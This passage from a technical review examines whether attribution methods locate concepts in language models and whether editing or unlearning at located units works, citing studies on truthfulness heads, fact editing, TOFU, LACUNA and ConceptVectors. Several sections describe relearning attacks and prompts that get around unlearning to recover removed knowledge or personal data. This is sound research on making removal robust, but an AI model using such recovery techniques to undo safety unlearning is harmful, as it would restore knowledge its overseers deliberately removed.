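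No method was best in every comparison. Integrated gradients produced more refusals in nine of ten comparisons on the two smaller Llama models, while the two methods split the comparisons evenly on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The layer-matched test covers only relevance propagation on one of these models, and it does not show that the chosen rows are necessary. Two lists with few rows in common both strengthened refusal, and Eswar and colleagues claim only that each list is sufficient and specific.

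### The best possible edit at a random location

Setting a unit to zero is a crude intervention, so when it works, the choice of unit probably mattered. A more flexible edit could work on almost any unit. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this with truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads.

Wang and Veitch began with inference-time intervention, a technique that Kenneth Li and colleagues developed. It trains a probe on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones and selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. While the model writes, the technique adds a fixed vector to each selected head's output, pointing from the average output for false answers to the average for true ones. Wang and Veitch scored the resulting answers for truthfulness and informativeness and multiplied the two scores, so that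 a model could not score well by giving true but uninformative answers.

With this simple edit, the selected heads did much better than 16 random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). This result alone doesn't establish that the heads encode truthfulness, though many studies would conclude that it does. The probe and the edit use the same activations, so a head where true and false answers are hard to separate also gives a noisy estimate of the direction to add. The edit may fail at such a head because the estimate is poor, even if the head is important.

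To remove this advantage, Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could for each set of heads. For the heads in one layer, the edit changes the residual stream r to

r + (a · o) Σ W_h b_h, summed over the chosen heads h

Here o contains the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, and W_h is the matrix that carries head h's output into the residual stream. Training chooses the vectors a and b_h to raise the probability of true answers relative to false ones, up to a set margin. The vectors b_h determine what the edit adds, and a · o scales it for each token.

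Training the edit at the 16 probe-selected heads worked about as well as training it at all the heads. But trained edits at 16 random heads often worked just as well, even at the same random heads where the simple edit had failed. Wang and Veitch then tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time and found five where a trained edit to that head alone worked as well as training at all the model's heads. None of the five had an accurate probe. If the sample is typical, roughly 70 to 430 of the model's 1,024 heads would work equally well.

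A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited location encodes the concept. Hundreds of heads cannot each be the only place where the model encodes truthfulness. Wang and Veitch argue that a successful edit of any behaviour is weak evidence about location unless the researcher also shows that edits at other locations work less well.

The experiment is less decisive about where the model represents truthfulness. Only b_h is restricted to the chosen heads. The vector a can read from every head in the layer, so an edit at a random head might rely on relevant information from other heads and use the random head only to write to the residual stream. Replacing a · o with a constant, or letting a read only from the chosen heads, would show how much this matters. Location still made some difference, since 19 of the 24 single heads did not match full training.

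Wang and Veitch also found that, with trained edits, the probe-selected heads did slightly better than random heads on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities of fixed true and false answers. A model can give the true answer a higher probability than the false one and still write something else. The selected heads may therefore have more to do with the model's ability to recognise true answers than with what it writes, which would fit their selection by a probe. Wang and Veitch do not regard the advantage as rigorous evidence that even this narrower ability is located in those heads.

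Chang and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. They restricted DEL to switching neurons off because gradient-based edits can succeed even at the wrong location. Comparing an edit with equally flexible edits at other locations becomes more important as the edit becomes more flexible.

### A mask for the wrong language

Random units can be too weak a baseline. An attribution method may select units that are very active or influential for any concept, and these could outperform random units even if they were unrelated to the concept being tested. A negative-control mask tests for this by using the same method to select units for a concept that should be irrelevant. If those units work as well as the ones selected for the right concept, the method's success is not specific to that concept.

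Hsieh and Lian (2026), in *Language Unalignability*, used both kinds of control when testing whether language-specific neurons are a good place to teach a model to translate Yami, an endangered language of Taiwan. In nine multilingual models, they used LAPE, the entropy score described earlier, to select up to 1 percent of the feed-forward neurons. They then trained the models on translations between Yami and Chinese, updating only the selected neurons within the feed-forward layers. They made the negative-control mask by applying LAPE to Russian, Vietnamese and Korean, and it shared essentially no neurons with the Yami mask.

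The table compares the Yami mask with the alternatives on BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation matches a reference. A positive difference favours the Yami mask.

| Compared with | Average difference in BLEU | 95% interval | Models with the same sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | +0.29 | −0.82 to 1.24 | 6 of 9 |
| Unrelated-language mask | +0.72 | −0.11 to 1.67 | 5 of 9 |
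| No mask | −3.75 | −4.65 to −2.90 | 9 of 9 |

The Yami neurons were not clearly better than random ones or than neurons for three unrelated languages. On two other translation scores, the interval for the unrelated-language comparison was just above zero, so the Yami mask may have a small advantage. Nine models are too few to show that the masks are equally good.

The design also makes an advantage hard to detect. Hsieh and Lian trained the attention layers without a mask in every condition, and most of the learning may have happened there. Korean and Vietnamese have also borrowed many words from Chinese, so their neurons may be useful for translating to and from Chinese even though the languages are unrelated to Yami. Masks for Filipino and English did worse than the negative control, but those models were also trained on different language pairs with machine-translated text, so the result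 is weak evidence about the neurons.

In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, other language neurons passed a strict control that shifted random neurons as far as the selected ones. Shifting the random neurons damaged other languages as much as the target language. Patching the selected neurons raised the loss in other languages by only 0.006, so nearly all of their effect was on the target language. Results were similar in a second model, SmolLM3-3B, where the loss in the target language rose by an average of 1.395 for the selected neurons and 0.010 for the control.

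That study used a different score, but LAPE's neurons also affected the target language when the researchers patched them. The two findings are compatible because patching measures whether a model relies on certain neurons for a language it already knows, while Hsieh and Lian measured whether training certain neurons is a good way to teach it a new one. Hsieh and Lian suggest that LAPE may select neurons that mark which language is present, though their experiments neither confirm nor rule this out. Patching such neurons could easily disrupt a language the model knows, but training them might not help it learn Yami vocabulary and grammar any more than training other neurons would.

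## Whether locating a concept helps to remove it

The "locate, then edit" approach changes only the units that an attribution method selects. It relies on the assumptions that the units where a model stores something are the best ones to change, and that leaving the others alone protects the model's other knowledge. If both were true, an engineer with two conflicting lists of units could try each, and the better list would remove the concept with less damage.

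Researchers have tested these assumptions on whole layers, value vectors and individual weights. Most results give little support to the first assumption, but they leave open whether location matters for removing knowledge permanently.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

Kevin Meng and colleagues published ROME, an editing method, together with causal tracing. ROME replaces a fact by changing the output matrix of one feed-forward layer, which they chose using tracing results averaged over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing a particular fact also predicts where an edit to that fact will work.

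They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly. For each fact, they measured how much of the answer's probability causal tracing restored at each layer. They then edited the fact at nine different layers, one at a time, and scored each edit by

(p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises p from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.5.

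At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also used regression to find how much of the variance in the scores each factor explained. Tracing explained 1.6 percent by itself, while the choice of layer explained 94.7 percent. Adding tracing to the choice of layer raised that only to 94.8 percent.

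This result is partly due to how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96 percent at every layer except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from the last layer, which leaves little for tracing to explain. When Hase and colleagues scored the edits on paraphrases of the prompt, there was more left to explain, but tracing still added little. The layer explained only 27.9 percent of the variance, and adding tracing raised this to 30.3 percent. Zero ablation was no better than tracing at predicting success. Looking only at the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers did not help either.

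Inserting a false answer also differs from removing a true one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried five editing tasks, each with four editing methods. Each range in the table covers the four methods.

| Task | What the edit does | Variance explained by layer | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Raises the probability of a chosen false answer | 68–95% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Raises the probability of the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 7–75% | 1.5 points |
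| Fact erasure | Lowers the probability of the true answer | 64–93% | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Raises the probability of the true answer | 38–91% | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Raises the probability of the true answer when noise hides the subject | 35–70% | 3.2 points |

Tracing helped most with fact forcing, the task most similar to it, since both try to recover the true answer from a noisy prompt. Tracing added at most 0.3 points for fact erasure, the task closest to the engineer's.

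These experiments used short English prompts and two fairly small models. They also compared whole layers, so a method could still be useful for choosing neurons within a layer.

### Why an edit can work somewhere else

Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, an edit to one layer can override what other layers contribute. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together add 5 to the logit of *Paris*. An edit to layer 6 that adds 8 to the logit of *Rome* makes the model answer *Rome*, even though layers 16 to 20 still add 5 to *Paris*. An edit to layer 6 could also subtract 5 from the logit of *Paris*, which would cancel the contribution of layers 16 to 20 without changing those layers.

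In a real model, later layers also depend on the output of earlier ones, so the layers' contributions don't simply add up. Hase and colleagues offer their explanation as a hypothesis and find it surprising, because swapping a transformer's layers usually damages the model badly, which suggests that it matters where information enters the residual stream.

They conclude that tracing shows where the model's internal states carry a fact, while editing shows where a change can alter the answer. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that tracing found the right place, much as Wang and Veitch found with trained edits to random attention heads. For the same reason, tracing may be right about where the information is even when it predicts editing success poorly.

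Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that some kinds of localization do help. They distinguish the components that look up a fact from those that later extract it and turn it into an answer. Methods that measure only the effect on the output, such as causal tracing, tend to select the extraction components. To find the lookup layers for facts about athletes, they trained a probe after each layer to predict the athlete's sport, then chose the feed-forward layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They fine-tuned only these layers to make the model name a different sport for some of the athletes.

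Guo and colleagues compared editing the lookup layers with editing the same number of parameters chosen by causal tracing or at random. On multiple-choice questions, models with edited lookup layers gave the new sport at least 40 percentage points more often than models edited at any other location. The researchers then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63 percent of the removed facts after edits based on causal tracing, but about 20 percent after edits to the lookup layers.

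The benefit of locating a concept depended on the task. When the edit changed the sport of every basketball player, most choices of location worked about equally well. But for individual athletes, editing layers chosen with a probe worked better than editing layers chosen by an intervention on the output. This matters to engineers because an ablation ranking would normally seem the safer guide to what to remove.

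### Measuring forgetting and retention together

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge (the forget set) and keeps the rest (the retain set), usually by fine-tuning it to stop giving the unwanted answers. Any method can always remove more knowledge by damaging the model more, so comparing two methods after an arbitrary amount of training can favour either one.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, compare the whole trade-off instead. They start with extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer the model needs to see before it can complete the rest:

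extraction strength = 1 − (tokens the model needs to see) / (tokens in the answer)

If a model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, its extraction strength is 0.75. Unlearning should lower this on the forget set and keep it high on the retain set.

To get different amounts of forgetting from one training run, they blend the weights of the original and unlearned models:

blended weights = (1 − α) × original + α × unlearned

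Increasing α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 gives 21 models, which they summarise with two metrics.

AUES is the area under the curve of retention against forgetting. A model that starts with perfect recall of both the forget set and the retain set scores 0.5 if it loses them at the same rate, and 1 if it loses the whole forget set before any of the retain set.

MU95 measures forget quality at the point in the series of blended models where general utility has fallen to 95 percent of its original level, which keeps the amount of damage fixed. Forget quality compares the model with one that never learned the forget set. It is negative in these experiments, and values closer to zero are better.

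### Located vectors against random ones

Lee and colleagues taught a model all the answers in TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, and used a tenth of the set as the forget set. They then ranked the model's value vectors by three methods. The first was the Activations score that Chang and colleagues tested. The second, MemFlex, selects vectors whose gradients on the forget set are large and point in a different direction from their gradients on the retain set. The third, WAGLE, estimates how much each weight contributes to forgetting and subtracts a penalty for interfering with retention.

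For each ranking, they used negative preference optimization (NPO) to change only the top 10 percent of vectors. NPO lowers the probability of the forget-set answers relative to the original model. The table compares the results with the average for three random selections of the same size. Higher scores are better on both metrics.

| Vectors changed | AUES, LLaMA-3.1-8B | MU95, LLaMA-3.1-8B | AUES, OLMo2-7B | MU95, OLMo2-7B |
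|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random vectors did best in every column. On LLaMA, the AUES scores for Activations and WAGLE differ from those for random vectors by about as much as random selections differ from each other, so they show only that these methods gave no advantage. On OLMo, random vectors were clearly better on AUES.

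The vectors located by the rankings seem to have more influence on the forget set than random vectors do. Lee and colleagues adjusted the learning rate so that each run nearly erased the forget set, and the random vectors needed a rate six times as high as the vectors chosen by Activations or WAGLE did. But the located vectors may have just as much influence on the retain set, which also consists of answers about invented authors.

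Changing some of the settings made little difference. With 5 percent of vectors, or with a different unlearning objective, WAGLE had a slightly higher AUES than random selection but a worse MU95. Lee and colleagues also tested WAGLE as its developers intended, choosing individual weights instead of vectors, and it did worse than random selection on both metrics. That comparison is weak evidence about location, because each selection contained 80 percent of the weights, so any two selections must share most of their members.

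*CLUE* (2025) reports that methods that locate units first, including WAGLE, preserve more of a model's other abilities than methods that fine-tune the whole model. This may be because they change fewer weights, regardless of which weights they change. Testing whether the choice of weights helps requires a comparison with a random selection of the same size.

### Unlearning where the knowledge was planted

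The rankings may have done badly because they missed the vectors that stored the answers. To test this, Lee and colleagues planted the answers in known vectors:

1. Train the whole model on the retain set.
2. Choose 10 percent of the value vectors at random and train only those on the forget set.
3. Unlearn the forget set by changing only the planted vectors.
4. Separately, unlearn it by changing only a different random 10 percent.

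They repeated this with five random seeds, four unlearning objectives and both models. The planted vectors had the higher average AUES in four of the eight comparisons and the lower in the other four, and the averages never differed by more than 0.007. No difference on either metric was close to significant (every p-value was above 0.3). A similar test on synthetic personal records also found no significant difference (0.482 for the planted vectors and 0.473 for the others).

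Five seeds are too few to rule out a small advantage. But random vectors had outperformed MemFlex's by 0.074 on OLMo, and a difference that large would have been hard to miss with five seeds.

Lee and colleagues then ran a test more favorable to the planted vectors. They trained each feed-forward layer to match its output in the model that had never learned the forget set, rather than training on the model's answers. Changing the other 10 percent reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the planted vectors.

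The feed-forward sum, o = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, helps to explain this. Adding d/mᵢ to the value vector of any one active neuron changes o by the vector d at a given token. To produce chosen changes at many tokens, the changes to the value vectors must satisfy one equation per token. A solution generally exists if there are at least as many adjustable vectors as tokens. Ten percent of a layer in LLaMA-3.1-8B is about 1,434 vectors, so almost any selection of that size can produce any desired changes at up to 1,434 tokens. The 400 forget-set answers contain more tokens than that, but an approximate solution may be good enough.

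This explanation suggests the result could change with a much smaller selection. It also assumes the goal is to reproduce certain outputs. Changing other vectors can cancel what the planted vectors contribute without altering them, and neither AUES nor MU95 would detect this.

### Planting personal data in individual weights

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) also planted information in known weights, but tested whether unlearning changes those weights and whether the information can return. They used versions of OLMo with 1 and 7 billion parameters and planted 1,200 profiles of invented people, including their e-mail addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licences.

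They divided the profiles into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5 percent of the individual weights, leaving out a few parts of the model such as the last two layers. When a training example contained a profile, only that group's weights could change. The training data also included ordinary text, which could change any weight. With 1 or 2 percent of the weights per group, the models failed to memorise enough of the data. The forget set came from three groups, so the data to remove was in 15 percent of the eligible weights.

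To measure localization precision, Boglioni and colleagues scored every weight by how much the unlearning method had changed it, or by how far the change had reversed the original planting. They computed the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight scores higher than a randomly chosen weight outside the planted set. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. They tried several ways of scoring the weights and reported the highest AUC for each unlearning method.

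They tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit changes the output matrices of a few feed-forward layers. In this test, MemFlex selects whole modules instead of value vectors. SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, can change the whole model. They compared these methods with an "oracle" that was given the weights where the forget set was planted and could change only those. The table shows the results for e-mail addresses, with the 1B model first and the 7B model second. MMLU is a general knowledge test.

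| Method | Forget-set tokens still correct | Retain-set tokens correct | Change in MMLU, points | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% / 37.1% | 58.8% / 69.2% | +0.1 / +0.2 | 0.500 / 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% / 1.6% | 98.0% / 100% | −1.5 / −1.5 | 0.500 / 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% / 9.8% | 100% / 100% | −1.8 / −28.8 | 0.515 / 0.512 |
| Oracle | 1.6% / 1.6% | 100% / 100% | −1.2 / −1.5 | 0.915 / 0.911 |

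The oracle's design guarantees its high AUC. If weights are scored by the size of their change, a method that changes only planted weights has an AUC of (1 + f)/2, where f is the fraction of planted weights it changes, because the unchanged planted weights tie with the weights outside the planted set. An AUC of 0.915 corresponds to changing 83 percent of the planted weights.

The design also largely explains the low scores of AlphaEdit and MemFlex. Because the planted weights are scattered at random, they make up about 15 percent of any large matrix, so a method that chooses between matrices will score close to 0.5 whichever ones it picks. Boglioni and colleagues also measured precision inside the chosen components and found no improvement. SimNPO's score is more informative because SimNPO could have changed the planted weights more than their neighbours, but barely did so.

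Judged by the models' outputs, the oracle removed e-mail addresses at least as well as any other method and did little damage. It was less effective than SimNPO on phone numbers, leaving 6.3 percent of the tokens correct in the 1B model and 11.0 percent in the 7B model, while SimNPO left 1.7 and 1.1 percent.

### Trying to bring the data back

Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models briefly on data about other invented people. They asked for each of the 100 forget-set profiles 200 times and counted how many leaked at least once. For e-mail addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex left many profiles recoverable, SimNPO left fewer, and the oracle left the fewest. For the numerical fields, SimNPO and the oracle were equally resistant to recovery. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model, an exception they don't explain.

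Mostly the same profiles leaked after SimNPO and after the oracle, so some of the data may be hard to remove. But few profiles leaked in either case, and Boglioni and colleagues treat the overlap as only a qualitative observation.

The attack was fairly weak. It reused the fine-tuning procedure that had taught the models to answer questions, which trains small matrices added to the last two layers. The planted weights are all in earlier parts of the model, so the attack could recover only what those parts still supplied. Retraining the whole model might recover more.

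### Why the two planted tests differ

Lee and colleagues found no advantage in changing the planted vectors, while Boglioni and colleagues found that an oracle method, which is given the location, did very well. The two experiments differ in several ways.

| | Lee and colleagues | Boglioni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where the forget set was planted | 10% of value vectors | 15% of eligible individual weights |
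| How it was planted | Separate training after the retain set | Mixed with ordinary text |
| What the planted location was compared with | Another 10% of value vectors, with the same objective | Other unlearning methods, with their own objectives |
| What they measured | Forgetting and retention in the outputs | Outputs, precision and whether the data returned |

The results are compatible if the location of an edit matters little for suppressing an answer but more for preventing its return. An edit elsewhere in the model that cancels the planted weights' contribution would leave those weights intact, and later training could undo the cancellation.

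Boglioni and colleagues did not directly test whether the oracle works well because it changes the right weights. The oracle differs from SimNPO in which weights it changes, how many it can change, and its objective, which raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. Neither the paper nor its appendices include a run with the oracle's objective on a random set of weights of the same size. Without this control, the results show only that a method restricted to the right weights can work well. If a random 15 percent worked equally well, the objective or the small number of weights would explain the oracle's performance.

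*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) uses the kind of control that is missing here. It compares three ways of making a classifier forget one of its classes, using a mask of the weights with the largest gradients, a random mask of the same size, or no mask, and keeps everything else the same.

*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) also argues that resistance to relearning depends on which weights change, not only on how far they move. Its score for predicting resistance mainly separates methods that change a few weights from those that change most of them, and is much less able to rank methods within the second group. The effect of which weights change is therefore also hard to separate here from the effect of how many change. The best support for an effect of location is still the experiment by Guo and colleagues, which included random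 selections of the same size, though it edited components chosen by analysis rather than a known storage site.

### Choosing units for the planned change

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) come close to running the missing control in *Storage Is Not Strategy*. They compared ten ways of choosing which value vectors to update in LACUNA's 7B model, including random selection, with the same objective and number of parameters. They scored each result as forgetting minus damage. Random selection came ninth of ten with NPO and last with SimNPO, so most of the locating methods helped on this model.

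The better methods can't have helped by finding the planted weights, though. Each value vector contains about the same share of them, so no selection of whole vectors could include many more than another. The methods must have helped in some other way, perhaps by choosing vectors with more influence on the answers.

On data derived from TOFU, the ranking was very different. Random selection came third of ten with both objectives, while WAGLE came last and MemFlex was among the worst three. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' results. But MemFlex was first or second on LACUNA's model, so success in one test does not reliably predict success in another.

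Qian and colleagues also planted synthetic facts in either a model's ordinary weights or small added matrices called LoRA. A scoring method distinguished the two locations almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.981. But unlearning a fact worked better where it was stored for only 17 of 36 facts. It worked better in the LoRA matrices for 35 of the 36, wherever the fact was stored. As in Hase and colleagues' experiment, one location was better for nearly every fact, so knowing where a fact was stored was little help in choosing where to unlearn it.

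Qian and colleagues therefore rank units by what the planned update would do to them. For each value vector, they multiply the update by the gradients of several losses to predict how far it would help forgetting, harm other abilities and disturb unrelated text. The score is

(predicted forgetting − predicted harm) / predicted disturbance

where the harm is the larger of two estimates, one for the retain set and one for other behaviour worth protecting, and counts as zero if both are negative. On the TOFU data, the vectors with the highest scores beat random ones by only 0.003 with NPO and 0.002 with SimNPO. They beat WAGLE's by 0.134 and 0.293. Most of the benefit therefore came from avoiding bad choices, which random selection also did.

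The best units also depend on the objective. When Qian and colleagues used this score to choose vectors for NPO and for SimNPO, the two lists shared a quarter of their vectors (a Jaccard overlap of 0.143). On LACUNA's model, the method that came first with NPO came eighth with SimNPO. All these scores are based on the models' outputs, and Qian and colleagues did not test whether the removed knowledge could return.

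### What this means for two conflicting lists

The engineer could try to choose between the two lists of fifty neurons by using each to unlearn the concept. The comparison should include several random lists of fifty neurons from the same layers, and should measure how much of the concept the model forgets when its other abilities are equally preserved. If the random lists do as well as the other two, the test cannot show which list identifies the concept's neurons. If one of the two lists does better, it is the better choice for that unlearning objective, but the other may still show more accurately where the concept is stored.

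Methods with identical scores can also affect a model very differently. For e-mail addresses in LACUNA's 7B model, MemFlex and the oracle had the same scores for forgetting, retention and MMLU in the table above, although only the oracle had targeted the planted weights. They differed on another output measure, the probability of the complete retain-set answers. After unlearning with MemFlex, this probability had fallen to almost zero, even though the model still ranked the correct tokens first. With the oracle, it stayed at 99.9 percent.

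If the engineer only needs the model to stop mentioning the concept, it may not matter which method's list of units is right, as long as the edit passes these tests. If the removal must survive fine-tuning by someone else, the engineer also needs to fine-tune each edited model and check whether the concept comes back.

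## What remains after the chosen units are removed

After the neurons on a list are deleted, the concept may survive in units that were not on the list, such as the active copy h₅ in the worked network. Deletion may also damage other concepts that share the deleted units. Even if the concept disappears at first, it can come back after a little more training.

### Concepts that return after pruning

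In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) removed a concept from language models and tracked its recovery. They fine-tuned three small models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, to label the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They then used Probeless to rank the components of the layer outputs for the concept of location names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained each model on the same task.

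The table shows how well two of the models labelled names of all kinds. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

| | DistilBERT, top half pruned | DistilGPT2, top half pruned | DistilGPT2, random half pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

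DistilBERT recovered almost completely within two epochs (passes through the training data). For location names alone, its F1 fell from 0.959 to 0.049 and returned to 0.941. But the original fine-tuning took only three epochs, so the recovery was not especially fast. The retraining data also contained many labelled place names, so the model could have relearned the concept from scratch.

The pruned neurons may not have been the important ones. In DistilGPT2, removing the top-ranked half did less harm than removing a random half, the opposite of what a good ranking should produce. Lo and colleagues ran the random baseline only on this model, so DistilBERT's collapse could be the effect of losing any half of its neurons.

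Lo and colleagues conclude that the concept moved to earlier layers. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of high-ranking neurons fell from 22 to 9 percent, while layer 4's rose from 14 to 20 percent. But pruning had removed about three quarters of the last layer, so few of its neurons remained to rank highly. When the researchers instead pruned neurons for person names, the surviving neurons in the last two layers still had the highest average rank after retraining.

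For DistilGPT2, the paper gives two conflicting distributions for the unpruned model. One has 26 percent of the high-ranking neurons in the last layer, and the other has 7 percent. The second closely matches the figures elsewhere for the pruned and retrained model, so two columns may have been swapped. If so, the concept moved towards the last layer.

There is better evidence that surviving neurons took on the concept in addition to those they already encoded. One DistilBERT neuron originally responded most to *1970*, *Bronze*, *Administrative*, *Thoroughbred* and *Egyptian*. After two epochs of retraining, its top words were *Palestinian*, *Maltese*, *Egyptian*, *Venezuelan* and *Damascus*, and *Bronze* was back on the list by the eighth epoch.

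Deeb and Roger proposed a stricter test of whether knowledge remains. They retrain the model on some of the removed facts, then test it on other removed facts that can't be inferred from the first group. If the model recovers those too, it must have kept them in some form.

### Unlearning that leaves the concept's vectors intact

Unlearning by fine-tuning can leave the units that carry a concept almost unchanged. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, tested this with a benchmark called ConceptVectors. They looked for value vectors that promote words related to one concept, such as Harry Potter, in Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B. The search had three steps:

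1. GPT-4 scored how clearly the 200 tokens that each vector most promotes express a single concept, and the researchers reviewed the best candidates by hand.
2. They added random noise to each chosen vector and asked the model about its concept and five others.
3. They kept a vector only if the noise substantially changed the answers about its own concept and had little effect on the rest.

This left 105 vectors in Llama and 180 in OLMo, out of about 350,000 candidates in each model. Hong and colleagues then applied several unlearning methods and checked how much each concept's vector had changed.

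The table gives results for Llama. The first column is the Jaccard overlap between the vector's top tokens before and after unlearning. The other two are BLEU scores comparing the model's answers with its original answers, so 1 means no change. MEMIT edits the value vectors in four layers, and RMU disrupts the model's internal activations on text about the concept.

| Method | Overlap of top tokens | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
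|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| NPO with a penalty for other changes | 0.980 | 0.195 | 0.298 |
| MEMIT, best version | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| RMU, stronger version | 0.722 | 0.129 | 0.253 |
| Erasing the concept vector | 0.058 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

The first two methods changed the answers a great deal but barely changed the vector, even when NPO could change only the feed-forward layers. One would expect this if an edit elsewhere cancels or suppresses the vector's contribution.

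Erasing the vector had a much more specific effect, but it did not remove all the knowledge. Answers about the concept still had a BLEU score of 0.532 in Llama and 0.331 in OLMo. Erasing a random concept's vector left the score close to 1, so the effect depends on which vector is erased. The effect is also partly built into the benchmark, which includes only vectors that already passed a similar test. Hong and colleagues treat changing these vectors as necessary but not sufficient for thorough unlearning.

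They also measured how strongly the model activated the vectors for ten selected concepts. On ordinary questions, the average activation was 2.50 in the original Llama, 2.14 after unlearning with gradient difference, and 1.42 after unlearning with DPO, which trains the model to prefer other answers. Prompts designed to get around the unlearning raised the averages in the two unlearned models to as much as 3.51 and 2.92, respectively. The same prompts raised the original model's average by about the same amount, to 4.02, so they activate vectors that are still in the model rather than specifically undoing the unlearning.

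Erasing the vector removes that opportunity. For the same ten concepts in Llama, Hong and colleagues could hold the BLEU score for answers about the target concept below 0.05 under these prompts while keeping the score for other concepts at 0.7 to 0.8. With most other methods, the target score was more than 0.4 higher at the same quality on other concepts. These ten vectors were tied unusually closely to their concepts, so the advantage may be smaller for knowledge spread over many vectors.

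### When the choice of method changes the result

The experiments by Guo and colleagues show most directly how disagreement between attribution methods can change the outcome of a removal. In one experiment, they trained the model to stop naming basketball as the sport of any basketball player, without teaching it a new answer. They then asked about the players using the training prompt and multiple-choice questions with four sports. The table shows how often the model still gave the right answer.

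| Components changed | Training prompt | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0% | 77% | 60% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20% | 85% | 61% |
| Lookup layers | 0% | 11% | 61% |
| Random | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| All feed-forward layers | 0% | 28% | 61% |
| Whole model | 0% | 20% | 60% |

On the training prompt, editing the units chosen by attribution patching and editing the lookup layers look equally effective. Only the multiple-choice questions show that the first edit left most of the knowledge accessible. A score of 11 percent is below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so the model may now be avoiding the answer *basketball*. Tests of the retained facts would not reveal this because they concern other sports.

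Training the whole model did nearly as well as training the lookup layers, so most of the gap in the table comes from how poorly the two output-based selections did. The random selection failed even on the training prompt, possibly because Guo and colleagues reused the learning rate they had tuned for causal tracing.

The lookup layers' advantage in the relearning test described earlier needs a similar qualification, because random selections and the whole model were competitive with them. The evidence against choosing components by their effect on the output is stronger than the evidence for choosing the lookup layers.

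Guo and colleagues also trained probes to predict an athlete's true sport from the edited models' activations. They trained the probes on athletes whose facts they had not changed, then applied them to the edited athletes. After output-based edits, the probes could still predict the original sport almost perfectly in some early layers. Their accuracy was lowest after lookup edits. Part of this difference is inevitable, because an edit to a late layer cannot change activations in earlier layers.

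Interventions can also find the lookup layers. Guo and colleagues used patching to find them for a broader set of facts, where the answers were too varied for a probe. They first identified the components that write the answer to the output, then looked for feed-forward layers that affect the answer through those components. Edits to these layers also held up best in multiple-choice questions. Which effect an intervention measures may matter more than whether the method is a probe or an intervention.

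In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) compared three rankings of the components of a hidden vector near the end of a model. The model's task was to name which of six emotions a sentence expressed. For each emotion, they set the top 30 percent of components in each ranking to zero. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell for the target emotion and then for the others.

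| Ranking | GPT-2 | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute activation | 74 / 10 | 81 / 51 |
| Probeless | 52 / 9 | 75 / 75 |
| Linear probe | 5 / 2 | 18 / 17 |

In GPT-2, deleting the probe's list left the emotion almost intact, while deleting an equally long list from either statistic removed much of it. The probe may have selected only some of the neurons that carry the same signal. Mean absolute activation has a built-in advantage in this test, since zeroing the largest activations changes the hidden vector most. In Llama, deleting Probeless's list damaged the other emotions as much as the target, so it was no use for removing the target alone.

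### Damage when concepts share units

Damage to related knowledge, like the postal addresses that disappeared together in the DEL benchmark, could come from the choice of units or from the model itself. If two concepts depend on the same units, even a perfect ranking cannot separate them. Researchers call this entanglement. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tested its effect by changing the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods the same.

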